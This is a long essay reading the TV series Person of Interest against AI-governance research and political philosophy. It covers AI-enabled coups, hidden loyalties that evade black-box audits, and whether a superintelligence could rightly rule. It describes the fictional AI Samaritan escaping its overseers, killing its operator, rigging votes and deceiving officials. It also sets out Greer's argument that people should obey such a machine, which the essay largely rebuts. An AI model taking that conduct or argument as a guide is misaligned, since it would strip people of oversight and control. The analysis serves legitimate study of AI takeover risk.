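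The persuasion experiments give some support to the idea of many rivals, because the largest models were not the most persuasive. GPT-4o's March 2025 version moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, although Hackenburg and colleagues believed both of those models were much larger. They also made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o by adding a second program that picked its most persuasive replies. If that holds for other abilities, an AI like Samaritan would face many competitors, some of them working for people it was trying to control.

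However, neither objection is very strong against the way Samaritan gains power. Decima's people obtain the feeds through bribery and deception before Samaritan can think for itself. A small group could attempt the same with a much weaker AI, even if they never intended to let the AI give the orders.

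## Who holds the power, Greer or Samaritan?

Greer holds the power until the night Samaritan comes fully online, and Samaritan holds it after that. The officials who approved the system think they have kept a share. One way to check is to ask whose order would be followed at each stage if the officials, Decima, Greer and Samaritan disagreed.

### Who could overrule whom

Before the 24-hour trial, the government could stop Decima by refusing to hand over the NSA feeds Samaritan needed, and Garrison's colleagues did refuse at first. During the trial, Garrison could presumably have ended the experiment early, but he didn't know that Greer was using it to hunt Finch. Samaritan couldn't overrule anyone yet. Its higher reasoning was not running, and it did what Greer told it.

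The deal in "A House Divided" moves the power to Decima. The officials can ask for information but can't give Samaritan an order. They keep only the ability to cut off the feeds. Decima then gives up its own control when Greer asks Samaritan for its commands.

In ".exe", Greer tells Finch that he can't control Samaritan, according to TVmaze. Greer has a motive to deny control, since Finch has just accused him of corrupting its code, but later events support him. Greer works out from Finch's answers that the Machine doesn't have the password that will release the virus. Samaritan then seals both men in the room and turns on the fire suppression system to suffocate them, which Greer considers worth the sacrifice. After he collapses, Samaritan's operatives still receive an order to eliminate all targets, so Samaritan didn't depend on any authority he had left.

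The officials' control of the feeds may have given them more power than they realized. Travers, the representative who cuts off Control in "Control-Alt-Delete," is the man Greer calls his "eyes and ears" inside her organization. According to TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 12*, he can do it with one tap on his phone. Garrison could have replied by cutting off Samaritan's feeds, which would have left both sides blind, but he gives in. At the end of the season, he also rejects Control's suggestion to go back to the Machine. Garrison never tries to cut off the feeds, and by then it might not have worked, because Samaritan had spent a year buying companies and recruiting people who could have found it other data.

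*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how several parties can lose control at once. It presents voting as a way for people to keep a government's goals in line with their own, because a government that ignores them can lose office. In Person of Interest, voters are supposed to control the officials, who think they can hold Decima to its contract, and Decima is supposed to control Samaritan. The voters lose control first, because nobody tells them the program exists. Greer then escapes the officials' control and gives up his own control of Samaritan, while Garrison still acts as if he could hold someone accountable.

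### A coup by a small group

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, examines how a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Coups have traditionally needed soldiers to join the plotters or at least stay out of their way, and officials to keep the government running afterward. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI that could do the soldiers' and officials' jobs would remove the need to win them over.

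The paper identifies three risk factors. The first is AI loyal to one leader, who could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. The second is hidden loyalty, where an AI's builders secretly make it serve them. An army might test such a system, find nothing wrong and deploy it, and the system could later act for its builders. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and use it to gain power before others can respond.

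Until Greer gives up command, Decima's operation looks much like a coup of this kind. A small private group bribes a congressman, stages a terrorist attack and gains control of the system the government uses to identify threats. Unusually for a coup, the president stays in office and Garrison authorizes the feeds himself, though under a false impression that Greer killed people to create.

The paper's plotters already have powerful AI and use it to seize power, while Greer has to seize some power before he can have powerful AI. He does this mostly by old methods and with plenty of human help, and he has what he wanted from the government by the time Samaritan can replace anyone. Greer and his fellow plotters then work for the system they installed instead of ruling.

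### How the risk factors fit Decima

Exclusive access best explains Greer's power. After Control shuts down Northern Lights, Decima has the only AI surveillance system the government can use. Greer's advantage isn't total, since the Machine still helps his enemies, but no official can consult it.

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, argues that exclusive access has become a more immediate danger, citing Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities by itself. Forethought had described a coup in which plotters hack a military's autonomous weapons, disabling some and taking over others, and the post considers Mythos the first model to make this look like a near-term threat. It adds that successful coups have often used very few troops with excellent timing, because the main task is to keep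 other forces from blocking the way. However, the hacking scenario requires armed forces to have widely deployed weapons that need no human operator, while the government's killers in the show are human.

The idea of a hidden loyalty only partly fits Samaritan. Garrison knows that Decima will control Samaritan, though not what Decima wants. During the trial, Samaritan secretly works for Greer while appearing to work for the government, but nobody had to build that loyalty into it, because Greer simply told it to find Finch.

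Samaritan's human agents fit the idea better. The A.V. Club describes Shelly Spencer, the supposed schoolteacher whom Control abducts, as a handler of moles inside Control's agency. Samaritan also has LeRoux in the FBI, and by "Control-Alt-Delete" its on-screen displays list assets in the Pentagon and the White House. These people hold ordinary government jobs and have presumably passed the usual checks, much as a disloyal AI passes its tests in the paper's scenario.

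The idea of an AI loyal to one leader fits Samaritan worst. Greer has no army or ministry to automate, and Samaritan obeys him only until he asks it to stop obeying. Samaritan also leaves Control, Grice and their colleagues in their jobs. If the paper's argument about cooperation is right, they are the people who should have been able to stop it.

### Why human refusal fails

Most of the people involved know too little about the plan to object to it. When Reese and Root catch Niall Jacobs, a member of Vigilance, he is carrying the worm that will black out New York, and he tells them he knows only his part. The A.V. Club points out that Yasin Said wrote code for Samaritan without knowing its purpose.

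Decima's own agents know more, so Greer needs another way to keep them in line. According to Person of Interest Wiki, each agent has an insurance policy that pays his family if he dies in an "accident", but capture cancels it. When Reese and Shaw corner an agent named Otto on a rooftop and tell him they only want to talk, he jumps. He might have been willing to betray Greer, but his family would have lost the payout.

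Control has the rank to ask questions, but she long ago stopped asking them. She tells the White House chief of staff that her program has "handled" 853 threats to national security, and makes clear to him that she means killed. Many of those names probably came from the Machine. When Said, at gunpoint, asks whether she has thought for even a second that Decima might be lying to her, she says no and shoots him. According to TV Tropes, she already has doubts and kills him to hide them. If so, she chooses to look obedient when refusing would have saved an innocent man.

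*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government, suggests that Samaritan didn't need to be superintelligent for this part of its rule. It finds that overreliance on automation, the merging of huge amounts of data and gaps in oversight, among other features, are helpful to authoritarians. None of these necessarily requires accurate or advanced AI. Control's agents kill the people on a list, and they would probably have done the same if a much cruder program had produced it.

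One of them, Devon Grice, does refuse. In "Honor Among Thieves", he catches Shaw, who once trained him, along with a thief named Tomas Koroa, but he lets them both go and deletes the security video. Samaritan recovers the video and repairs enough of it to identify Koroa, then sends Martine to find out who the woman with him was, so the refusal gives Shaw only a few weeks. Grice could make this choice because he knew Shaw personally and had his own opinion of her, whereas he had no such knowledge of the programmers in Detroit.

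Grice's disobedience also leads indirectly to his death. Control tells him that she would normally have him executed for letting Shaw go, but that doing so proves he isn't working for Samaritan. She therefore trusts him with her secret investigation, and he dies in the Correction for helping her. Control can't resist Samaritan alone, but asking for help exposes the people she asks. She takes precautions, such as calling Grice from a park on a satellite phone, but Samaritan sends a cyclist past to plant a microphone.

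Writers on real military AI worry about losing this kind of refusal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the world avoided nuclear war partly because people kept enough control over the weapons, and asks whether military AI would allow similar disobedience. It suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in charge.

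The best-known example of such judgment is probably Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 reported a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. Petrov had reason to doubt the warning because the system showed only a handful of missiles, and he expected a real attack to involve far more. Control's agents get only a name and an order, so requiring a human to pull the trigger would not have helped Said.

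### Which safeguards would have stopped Greer?

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set rules against helping with coups, have independent groups test whether their models follow them, and check the models for hidden loyalties. Developers should secure their systems even against their own executives. They should share information about what their AI can do and give several independent parties access to it. Governments should require these measures, hire people who understand the technology, and buy military AI from more than one supplier. No one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

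Decima's internal rules could not have stopped Greer, because he runs the company, so someone outside it would have had to. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on protecting AI from tampering, explains why this is a problem even at a lawful firm. Senior leaders can often override security controls and come up with a justification for unusual access. A sudden leap in AI's abilities could also give them an unusually strong temptation to make it serve them.

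Very early on, the government might have left Greer with nothing to sell if it had guarded Claypool's drives or the NSA's experimental chip as closely as a nuclear weapon.

An audit is less certain to have worked. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model from outside usually missed a hidden loyalty, while checks of its training data were much more reliable. Even those checks might have cleared Samaritan, because Greer used it during the trial by giving it ordinary instructions. But an official with a record of every search would have seen that Samaritan's first task was to find Harold Finch, not the terrorist Greer had promised. Garrison could have asked for such a record when he visited the warehouse, but he didn't.

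Real AI companies now face questions about access and audits. In November, Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That could prevent some misuse by outsiders, but it would leave the strongest AI under the control of very few people. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. In December, six companies, including these two, agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the underlying accord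 as "nonbinding". The auditors' announced job is to monitor model safety, which may or may not include checking how a company's leaders use the models.

A second supplier would probably have helped the officials most. Shortly before Vigilance attacks the hotel, the Machine gives Finch's team the numbers of five people: Garrison, Control, Rivera, the NSA general and Greer. The government doesn't get this warning because it has given up the Machine. The officials would not have learned from the numbers that Greer was behind the attack, but they might have got everyone out of the hotel. A second supplier can be hard to find. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of business use of language models through the developers' programming interfaces.

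Greer also gets officials to drop their safeguards by giving them an emergency. Within hours, Garrison approves something the President's adviser had called too risky. A rule that Garrison could waive by himself would not have prevented this. It might have helped to require that a court or a congressional committee also agree, though Greer had already bought one committee chairman.

Most of these measures assume a plotter who wants to rule. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argues that such a person could easily lose power to the AI, because he would have to trust it to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the AI had its own aims, it could then take over. Samaritan doesn't have to take command from Greer, because he offers it willingly. The officials didn't need to foresee this to prevent it, since Greer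 couldn't have handed over command if they had kept him from getting sole control of Samaritan.

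## Why does Greer want people to serve a machine?

Greer schemes for years to get control of Samaritan, then gives up that control as soon as Samaritan can think for itself. His reasons go back to London in 1973, shown in flashbacks in "The Cold War."

### A spy loses his country

Greer is then a young officer in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, with orders to kill Oleg Luski, a KGB agent living in London. He and a colleague chase Luski at night. Luski kills the colleague, and Greer shoots Luski and questions him. Luski says that he has been working for MI6 and that its deputy chief, Blackwood, is a KGB agent. According to TV Tropes, Blackwood ordered the killing to keep this secret.

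Greer lets Luski live because the cause that made them enemies no longer matters to him. Then he confronts Blackwood in his office. Person of Interest Wiki quotes him predicting that "these invisible lines will soon be erased" and that wars between nations will become as antiquated as MI6. He shoots Blackwood, takes his own personnel file and burns it. The file is labeled "GREER, M.", so even the name John is an alias.

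According to the wiki, Greer concludes that political borders are meaningless, that "King and country" is an illusion and that loyalty is for sale. He later acts on the last belief by buying a congressman and paying the families of agents who die without talking. He also recruits people whose side has betrayed them. Kara Stanton, the former CIA agent who planted Decima's virus, worked for him in exchange for the name of the person who had betrayed her, according to Fanlore's *Greer*.

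Greer's betrayal in 1973 explains why he gave up on governments, but not why he thought something else should rule. As Mark Watches points out, Reese and Shaw's employers betrayed them too, but the two ended up saving strangers in New York.

### The argument in six steps

Greer never lays out his whole case in one speech. Most of it comes from two conversations with Finch, in "A House Divided" and ".exe", which together amount to roughly this:

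1. Human institutions are corrupt. Greer learned this from Blackwood, and nothing about McCourt or Garrison would have changed his mind.
2. People need structure, and nations can no longer provide it. During the New York blackout, Greer looks out at the dark city and remembers his childhood in the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. He tells Finch that the era of the nation-state is over and that alliances are an illusion.
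3. A machine doesn't have the appetites that corrupt people. Greer says he wants to live under a more just rule, and that Samaritan will make its decisions by pure logic.
4. Lesser minds shouldn't control such a machine. Finch explains that he restricted the Machine because its abilities were growing exponentially and it might one day decide that humanity was irrelevant. Greer accuses him of hobbling it and says he will celebrate Samaritan's brilliance, not muzzle it.
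5. Somebody will build another ASI anyway. In ".exe", Finch says that once his virus has destroyed Samaritan, people can decide their own fate again. Greer warns him that a new ASI will eventually arise.
6. Humanity won't survive without one. Greer says that the Great Filter is coming and that Samaritan is building an ark. In discussions of why nobody has found alien civilizations, the Great Filter is whatever stops life from spreading through space, and it could still lie ahead of us. According to The Workprint's *‘Person of Interest’: “.exe” Review* (2016), Greer says only an ASI can save the planet, or get people to another one.

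Greer concludes that people should obey Samaritan.

The fourth step separates Greer from his allies in government. Garrison and Control could agree that officials are often corrupt and that Samaritan is clever, and still want a human to be able to overrule it. Greer presents the fourth step as respect for a greater mind, but he could also infer it from the first step. If people in power can't be trusted, then whoever controls Samaritan might be another Blackwood.

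Greer makes the last two steps of his argument two years later, when Finch is about to destroy Samaritan. He had been saying that Samaritan would rule better than people do, but now he says that people can't avoid an artificial superintelligence and can't live without one. The Machine's simulations partly support the first of these claims, because they show Samaritan coming into existence even if Finch had never built the Machine. Finch takes this as a reason to go ahead with the virus, since in a world without the Machine nobody could have stopped Samaritan.

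Greer's argument also has a religious side. When Finch objects that humanity has always survived on its own, Greer answers, "With a little help from the gods." He has compared artificial superintelligences to the Greek gods before, and he applies Hamlet's "how like a god" speech to the Machine as praise. TV Tropes points out that the Greek gods are petty and vindictive, and that Hamlet is being bitterly sarcastic.

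### What Samaritan says for itself

Samaritan gives its own reasons when it talks to the Machine through Gabriel and Root. It agrees with the second step of Greer's argument, saying, "Human beings need structure, lest they wind up destroying themselves." According to Gizmodo's summary, Samaritan also regards free will as an excuse for ideology, which leads to killing. The Machine replies that free will is worth preserving and that the world should belong to humanity.

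Samaritan also says it won't exterminate people, because both ASIs depend on the information people generate and would have no purpose without humanity. This gives Samaritan a reason to keep people alive, but not to treat them well. Shortly before its destruction, it explains more of its plan. According to Person of Interest Wiki, it wants to reshape the world so that humanity operates as efficiently as possible, and it eliminates those who refuse.

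The best part of Samaritan's speech is its complaint that the Machine tried to kill it almost as soon as it came online. It asks why the Machine deserves to live any more than it does. The Machine answers that it has a moral code. Samaritan says it has seen that code waver, which seems fair, since the Machine had sent Finch's team to kill Congressman McCourt. Finch brings up McCourt in the same episode while arguing with Shaw over whether any ASI can be benevolent.

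Samaritan then undermines this impression by declaring itself a god and threatening to destroy the Machine. Its resentment over an old attack and its desire for worship are hard to reconcile with Greer's promise of pure logic. Its argument also relies more on its own power than Greer's does. The A.V. Club summarizes that argument as the claim that artificial superintelligences should take charge because they are more powerful than people and people are chaotic. Greer, by contrast, says that the result would be more just.

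### Trying to win over Root and Finch

Greer wants converts, and Root is an obvious candidate because she already thinks of the Machine as a god. At the end of "Allegiance", he waits for her in a subway station and invites her to join him. TV Tropes notes an easily missed line in which he seems to offer to merge her mind with Samaritan. She stays loyal to the Machine.

Greer barely tries to recruit Finch in their first long talk, in "A House Divided". He admits that he kidnapped Finch because Finch is the only man who could destroy Samaritan, and that the world won't need Finch once Samaritan is online.

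In "Q&A", Samaritan's side tries to persuade Finch with evidence instead. Claire Mahoney, the young mathematician it recruited through the Nautilus game, forces him at gunpoint to visit a school that Samaritan runs. Claire is the best proof that someone can come to believe in Samaritan without being in on Greer's plan from the beginning. TVovermind's *Q & A* (2024) compares her to Root because both are brilliant and alone, and both turn to power to cope with a bad world. Claire had lost her parents a year before Samaritan offered to protect her, so loneliness may have drawn her to it as much as the school did.

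Greer makes his most serious attempt to persuade Finch in ".exe", after his men catch Finch at the NSA's headquarters. Finch has loaded the virus but hasn't yet spoken the password. Greer shows him Samaritan's good works and says that it wants the Machine as a companion on the ark. He argues that Finch can save the Machine too if he lets Samaritan live.

According to TV Tropes, Greer claims that Samaritan mourned when it believed it had killed the Machine at the end of season 4. This claim appeals to what Finch cares about most, but he has reason to doubt it, because by the start of the next episode Samaritan was hunting for the briefcase that held the Machine's surviving code.

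According to TVmaze, Finch says he will never cede control and let the two ASIs join, because they will never know whether Samaritan has any concern for human lives. Greer smiles because he has been trying to find out whether the Machine knows the password, and Finch's refusal to cede control implies that he never shared it.

So the conversation was an interrogation, but the offer may also have been genuine. If Finch had accepted, Samaritan would have survived without anyone having to die. After Greer's death, Samaritan makes a similar appeal to Finch on a computer screen, again warning him that the virus will kill the Machine.

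### Shaw's field trip

Samaritan uses a much more disturbing method to persuade Shaw. During her captivity, it puts her through simulations so detailed that she mistakes them for real life, and it gets information by watching what she does in them. The simulations run one at a time, in real time. According to Person of Interest Wiki, Samaritan ran 6,741 of them in at most nine months.

The wiki's account of what follows, in "A More Perfect Union" and the episodes around it, relies on what Shaw says afterward. Samaritan took her on a virtual "field trip". Later it let her travel with Jeremy Lambert for real because it thought it had achieved its "secondary objective", presumably her conversion. By then she could no longer tell whether a trip was real or simulated.

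What Shaw saw on the virtual trip is not evidence of how Samaritan governs, because Samaritan made it up. Nor is anything Greer says to her inside a simulation, since Samaritan would be generating his words. Even if she had agreed to serve Samaritan, that would have meant very little after thousands of false experiences. She escapes and goes back to Finch's team.

The scene in ".exe" in which Greer gets rid of Garrison also needs care, because it happens only in a simulation by the Machine, his opponent, and is a prediction of what he would have said. In it, Greer says that Samaritan follows only its own mandates and that Garrison's colleagues should focus on their jobs while they still have them. This sounds like him, and The Workprint reports that the Machine gives its simulated world 96.8 percent certainty.

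### The queen's sacrifice

Once Greer has his answer about the password, the door seals and the fire suppression system starts removing the air. He tells Finch that Samaritan will kill them both and that it is worth the sacrifice. If nobody else knows the password, Finch's death will save Samaritan. The Workprint compares this to a queen's sacrifice in chess, where a player gives up the strongest piece to win the game.

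Greer keeps talking as he and Finch choke, and insists that history will revere them. The Workprint asks how it could, when hardly anyone is allowed to know that Samaritan exists. WhatCulture's *10 Best Person Of Interest Episodes* adds that Greer used up his breath praising Samaritan and so couldn't stop Finch from escaping. Greer collapses first, and Finch crawls to the door and sees the Machine displaying the code on his phone, which is on a table outside. The Machine can reach the phone because Reese and Shaw have found a wireless modem in the building.

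Greer was right that Finch hadn't told the Machine the password, but the Machine had worked it out from knowing Finch so well, as it reveals just before he enters it. It could have released the virus even if Finch had died in that room. Greer, who had spent years telling people to respect superior minds, underestimated the Machine and gave his life for a plan that couldn't have worked.

Greer is sincere despite his mistake. Decima's agents were expected to die rather than talk, and Greer accepts the same for himself. Doux Reviews (2016) warns against comparing his death to Root's, because she gave her life to save her god, while Greer let his god kill him. The contrast extends to the two ASIs, since the reviewer thinks the Machine would give up its own life for one of its people. But like Root, Greer believes he is dying so that his god can live.

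### True believer or a man who wants control?

Reviewers disagree about Greer's motives. At the end of season 3, io9 concludes that he wants more than power and is "a true believer", an evil version of the people who look forward to superintelligent machines transforming the world. SpoilerTV's *.Exe* review (2016) likewise sees him as Samaritan's servant from the moment it comes fully online. The on-screen labels fit this reading, since the Machine labels Finch "Admin" while Samaritan labels Greer "Primary", its first asset.

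The Mark Watches review, by contrast, argues that Greer "wants control" and has no interest in a more peaceful world. Samaritan lets him force people into his own vision of order. In the review's account, the events of 1973 left him with a grudge and a very low opinion of human beings, and his talk of justice is a cover.

Some evidence supports this. Greer calls the system "My Samaritan" and tells Finch that he has felt "the power of creation" himself. Doux Reviews (2014) at first took the line to be about Samaritan, then reconsidered it after learning that Greer had created Vigilance. TV Tropes notes that he likes to be present for the downfall of people who believe in their country, and that he lectures both Collier and Control when they are at his mercy. He also kills Sulaiman Khan, a computer expert who is fascinated that an ASI exists and might have joined him willingly.

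Greer treats his other captives inconsistently. He pours tea for Finch's former fiancée, Grace, and blindfolds her during the exchange so that she won't learn Finch is alive, although he gains nothing by it. In "Asylum", however, he seems almost gleeful that Root is about to have her head cut open.

Greer's actions are strong evidence that he doesn't want personal power. He gives up command when he could have kept it, and he dies for a system that he expects to go on without him. He does want everyone to be controlled, but he wants Samaritan to do it. The A.V. Club suggests that he has only shifted his allegiance from human beings to an AI. He spent his youth obeying MI6, and after 1973 he had nobody he thought worth obeying.

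Greer is sincere in his beliefs, but he still deceives people. He tells Garrison that Samaritan obeys, while he tells Finch that he never meant to control it. Collier and Control both think they are serving a cause, and Greer uses their loyalty for a purpose he hides from them, much as Blackwood used Greer's. TV Tropes draws a similar parallel.

### Does the series give him a fair hearing?

Greer gets more attention than most television villains. He has his own flashbacks, and in season 5 his voice replaces Finch's narration whenever Samaritan takes over the opening credits. He is also right about some things. The officials he deals with are corrupt or careless, and Samaritan does some good.

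Critics disagree about how well he argues. Doux Reviews called him "an unbelievably bland villain" after "A House Divided" and thought his talks with Finch fell flat. SpoilerTV found the two men's scenes in ".exe" superb. Telltale TV also enjoyed them, though its reviewer considered Greer fanatical and insane by the end.

Woodbury (2015), in *Welcome to the Machine*, thinks the show took too long to give Greer a motive as deep as the other characters', and only began to do so in his confrontation with Control at the end of season 4. Woodbury compares him to the legalists of ancient China, who hoped that an impersonal system of law could make up for the failings of any ruler, and to Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who thought a sovereign could do whatever he judged necessary to keep the peace. Woodbury also offers Greer an argument that would suit him, since he grew up under bombing.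 The Spanish Inquisition, despite its notoriety, was much less gruesome than the Thirty Years' War, so a harsh authority might be better than letting people fight over their beliefs.

The script gives Samaritan a weaker case. Some viewers discussing "The Cold War" on MetaFilter found Samaritan's threats silly. One suggested that it would have been more convincing and more frightening if it had pointed to how terribly people treat each other and asked the Machine to help fix them. Others defended the scene, arguing that Samaritan is very young and, unlike the Machine, never had a teacher like Finch. A commenter on Telltale TV's review wished the show had followed how Samaritan came to think as it does, instead of going straight to a battle between two powers.

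The Great Filter is potentially Greer's strongest argument, because a real threat of extinction could justify risks that a promise of better government could not. But he doesn't raise it until the second-to-last episode, shortly before he dies, and he offers no evidence that Finch could check.

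## Would a wiser machine have the right to rule?

Greer's case is strongest if we grant that Samaritan understands the country far better than any official does, that nobody can bribe it, and that fewer people die under its rule than would die without it. He concludes from this that people should obey it.

To justify obeying Samaritan, Greer has to show more than that it can get its way. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the political philosopher David Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. He contrasts it with brute power, which people can use rightly or wrongly, like a knife. Samaritan has brute power, but it has authority only if its commands create a duty to obey.

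Thomas Hobbes and David Hume thought governments were generally legitimate if they provided enough peace and public benefit, a standard that would help Greer's case. Most theorists require more than that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004).

### Doing better by obeying

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed the test that helps Greer most. You have some reasons for acting that don't depend on anyone's orders. On Raz's view, a ruler normally has authority over you if you would probably follow those reasons better by accepting the ruler's directives as binding than by deciding for yourself.

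For example, people already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, but few could calculate how much that is. A tax system can set the amount for them, and its directive then replaces their own reasoning about what to contribute. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Members don't have to weigh the arguments again each time they see an inflatable slide, because the board has already done so.

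Raz's test suits Greer's case very well, since it doesn't require a vote, anyone's consent or a human ruler. Raz sometimes defers to others because his knowledge is limited, his judgment may be biased and his resolve may fail, and Greer thinks much the same of people in general. Raz also believed that political authorities earn much of their legitimacy by coordinating people, which Samaritan did very well on its good day in New York. Rachel Farrow, who was planning to kill her abusive husband that day, clearly did better by listening to Samaritan's agent.

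But most Americans never get a directive from Samaritan. It jams their phone lines, changes their votes and arranges for their employers to fire them, and they can't obey or disobey a ruler they have never heard of. The philosopher David Enoch argues that someone exercising authority must intend to give people a reason to act and must let them recognize that intention. Samaritan usually hides its role from the people it affects, so even if its interventions do them good, it is managing them without exercising authority over them.

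The people who do receive orders don't always do better by following them. Control's agents had good reason to stop terrorists and to avoid killing innocent people, and they would have done both better by investigating Samaritan's former programmers than by shooting them. Raz requires directives to rest mainly on reasons that already apply to the people receiving them, and Samaritan's wish to get rid of its programmers gave Control's agents no reason to kill anyone.

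Raz later added that people must be able to learn through reasonable inquiry that a ruler passes his test. Otherwise, as Placani quotes him, their belief in its authority is "haphazard". Samaritan's agents tried to kill Detective Fusco after he made such inquiries about missing people.

Placani doubts that even ordinary authorities can meet this condition. Someone may have good reason to act as if a ruler were legitimate without having good reason to believe that it is. Greer could therefore object that Raz asks too much of any authority. Still, a government that publishes its budget and tolerates reporters gives people some evidence for judging its legitimacy, whereas Samaritan destroys the evidence people would need to judge its own.

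Raz's test also limits authority to the people who would do better by obeying, and to the matters on which they would. He doubted that ordinary states have all the authority they claim. He made a further exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could pick better friends for a man than he would pick for himself. On this view, Samaritan might have authority over New York's trains but not over who becomes governor.

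Some philosophers think even this is too generous. Thomas Christiano imagines George, an opponent of the Nazis who agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he will be worse at it than anyone else they could hire. George slows production most by doing what the Nazis tell him, so Raz's test seems to give them authority over him. The mayor of Maple, the town Samaritan runs as an experiment, has reason to follow her emailed instructions because they come with death threats. Obedience makes sense in both cases, but it would be odd to say that whoever gives the orders has a right to give them.

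Greer's best reply is that Samaritan could stop ruling in secret. It could publish its record, let independent auditors count the dead and invite people to judge the results. An open Samaritan would be a much better ruler than the one in the show, and Raz's test doesn't require people to understand its reasoning as long as they can assess how well it rules.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of legitimate government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He sets six requirements for a superintelligent ruler with limited powers, including accountability and the possibility of shutting it down, and finds that it would seriously fail four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by keeping the ruler to a limited role and preparing society for its breakdown. For the other two, he thinks we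 would need new political theory to explain how citizens could accept reasons they can't understand, or be free under a permanently superior power.

Rost also points out that checks on power could fail together. A legislature can question a central bank, and if that doesn't work, there are other ways to restrain the bank. Every check on a superintelligence depends on the same human ability to tell what it is doing.

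This is a good reason for caution, but Rost may underestimate how much people can judge from results. They can judge Samaritan by the number of murders without understanding it, provided that someone independent counts them. They would have far more trouble judging a plan whose benefits are supposed to arrive in 50 years, such as Greer's ark.

### Knowing best and being in charge

Estlund's objection applies even if everyone can see that Samaritan makes better decisions. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know what should be done are entitled to rule, and answers it with the question "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Patients defer to doctors because doctors know more, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

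Estlund uses religion to show what is wrong with the inference. Suppose a religion you don't believe in is true and has consequences for politics. If knowledge alone gave people authority, that religion's followers would be entitled to rule you, even though you don't know that they are right.

Estlund thinks a justification for power has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including some mistaken ones. He doesn't require everyone to agree before a government can be legitimate, since we can ignore objections from people who are crazy or vicious, or who think their race should rule the others. In Cato Unbound (2006), he argued that experts' superior knowledge can't justify their rule if some reasonable citizens could doubt that knowledge, even if he doesn't.

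Greer could use a reply from the economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" sounds like a better claim to rule than "because there are more of us". Caplan also suspected that Estlund's appeal to what people can generally accept was close to a circular defense of democracy.

Caplan has a point that being numerous doesn't make people right, but Estlund's defense of democracy doesn't assume that it does. He thinks democracy has authority because it does better than chance at finding good answers, and does so in a way that people can generally accept. Fairness alone wouldn't be enough, since tossing a coin is fair too. He admits that some experts might do better than democracy.

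His comparison with juries is a particular problem for Samaritan. A jury's verdict is binding, within limits, even when it is wrong, and a vigilante who kills a guilty man after a proper trial has acquitted him still does wrong. By the same reasoning, Samaritan could be a vigilante even if everyone it executes in New York as a murderer is guilty.

Greer could also argue that the situation is too urgent to let reasonable doubters veto Samaritan's rule. Some philosophers think certain goals, such as rescuing people from violence and disorder, are important enough to justify a state's authority without consent. Preventing human extinction would surely qualify. A. John Simmons objects that this view would let a state annex its neighbor's territory as long as it governed well. Anna Stilz thinks political institutions should reflect people's own judgments and priorities, because otherwise much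 of their life can seem "hostile, threatening, and completely beyond one's grasp". The people of Maple might describe their lives that way after Samaritan changed the terms of its experiment.

A real emergency would weaken these objections, but Greer would have to show people that there is one.

The article *Authority and Expertise* accepts that political expertise exists, but argues that an expert's authority is justified only as a remedy for our own failings, and only if the remedy doesn't bring back very similar problems. This seems particularly relevant to Greer, who wants Samaritan to rule because people in power lie, take bribes and betray those who trust them. To put Samaritan in power, he bribes a congressman, stages an atrocity and betrays Peter Collier, and Samaritan later frames its own programmers.

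### Life under a good ruler

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot. He pointed out that the despot would also have to be all-seeing, with detailed, accurate information about every branch of government in every district, and would have to attend to it all in a 24-hour day. Mill thought no human could do this, but Samaritan comes close.

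Mill then grants the despot these powers and still objects, because of the effect on everyone else. People rarely think hard about public affairs unless their thinking may have some effect. If a ruler does all that thinking for them, most will lose interest, turn to their private comforts and care less about a country they can do nothing for. Mill therefore considers a good despotism more harmful than a bad one in any country "at all advanced in civilisation". He believes that the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans too docile to resist Tiberius.

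In Greer's defense, Samaritan's secrecy avoids some of this, since Americans still campaign, argue and vote. Mill imagines a despot who holds his power in reserve and lets public business go on as if the people governed themselves. But sooner or later, he says, public opinion will turn against such a ruler, who must then either give way or suppress it. Samaritan can instead change the vote count. People stay interested in politics only because they don't know that their votes have stopped counting.

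Mill also thought that if a despot really educated people, they would eventually demand control over their own lives. This suggests a problem for Samaritan's school, because students taught well enough would want to know who was running the country, and Samaritan has people killed for asking that.

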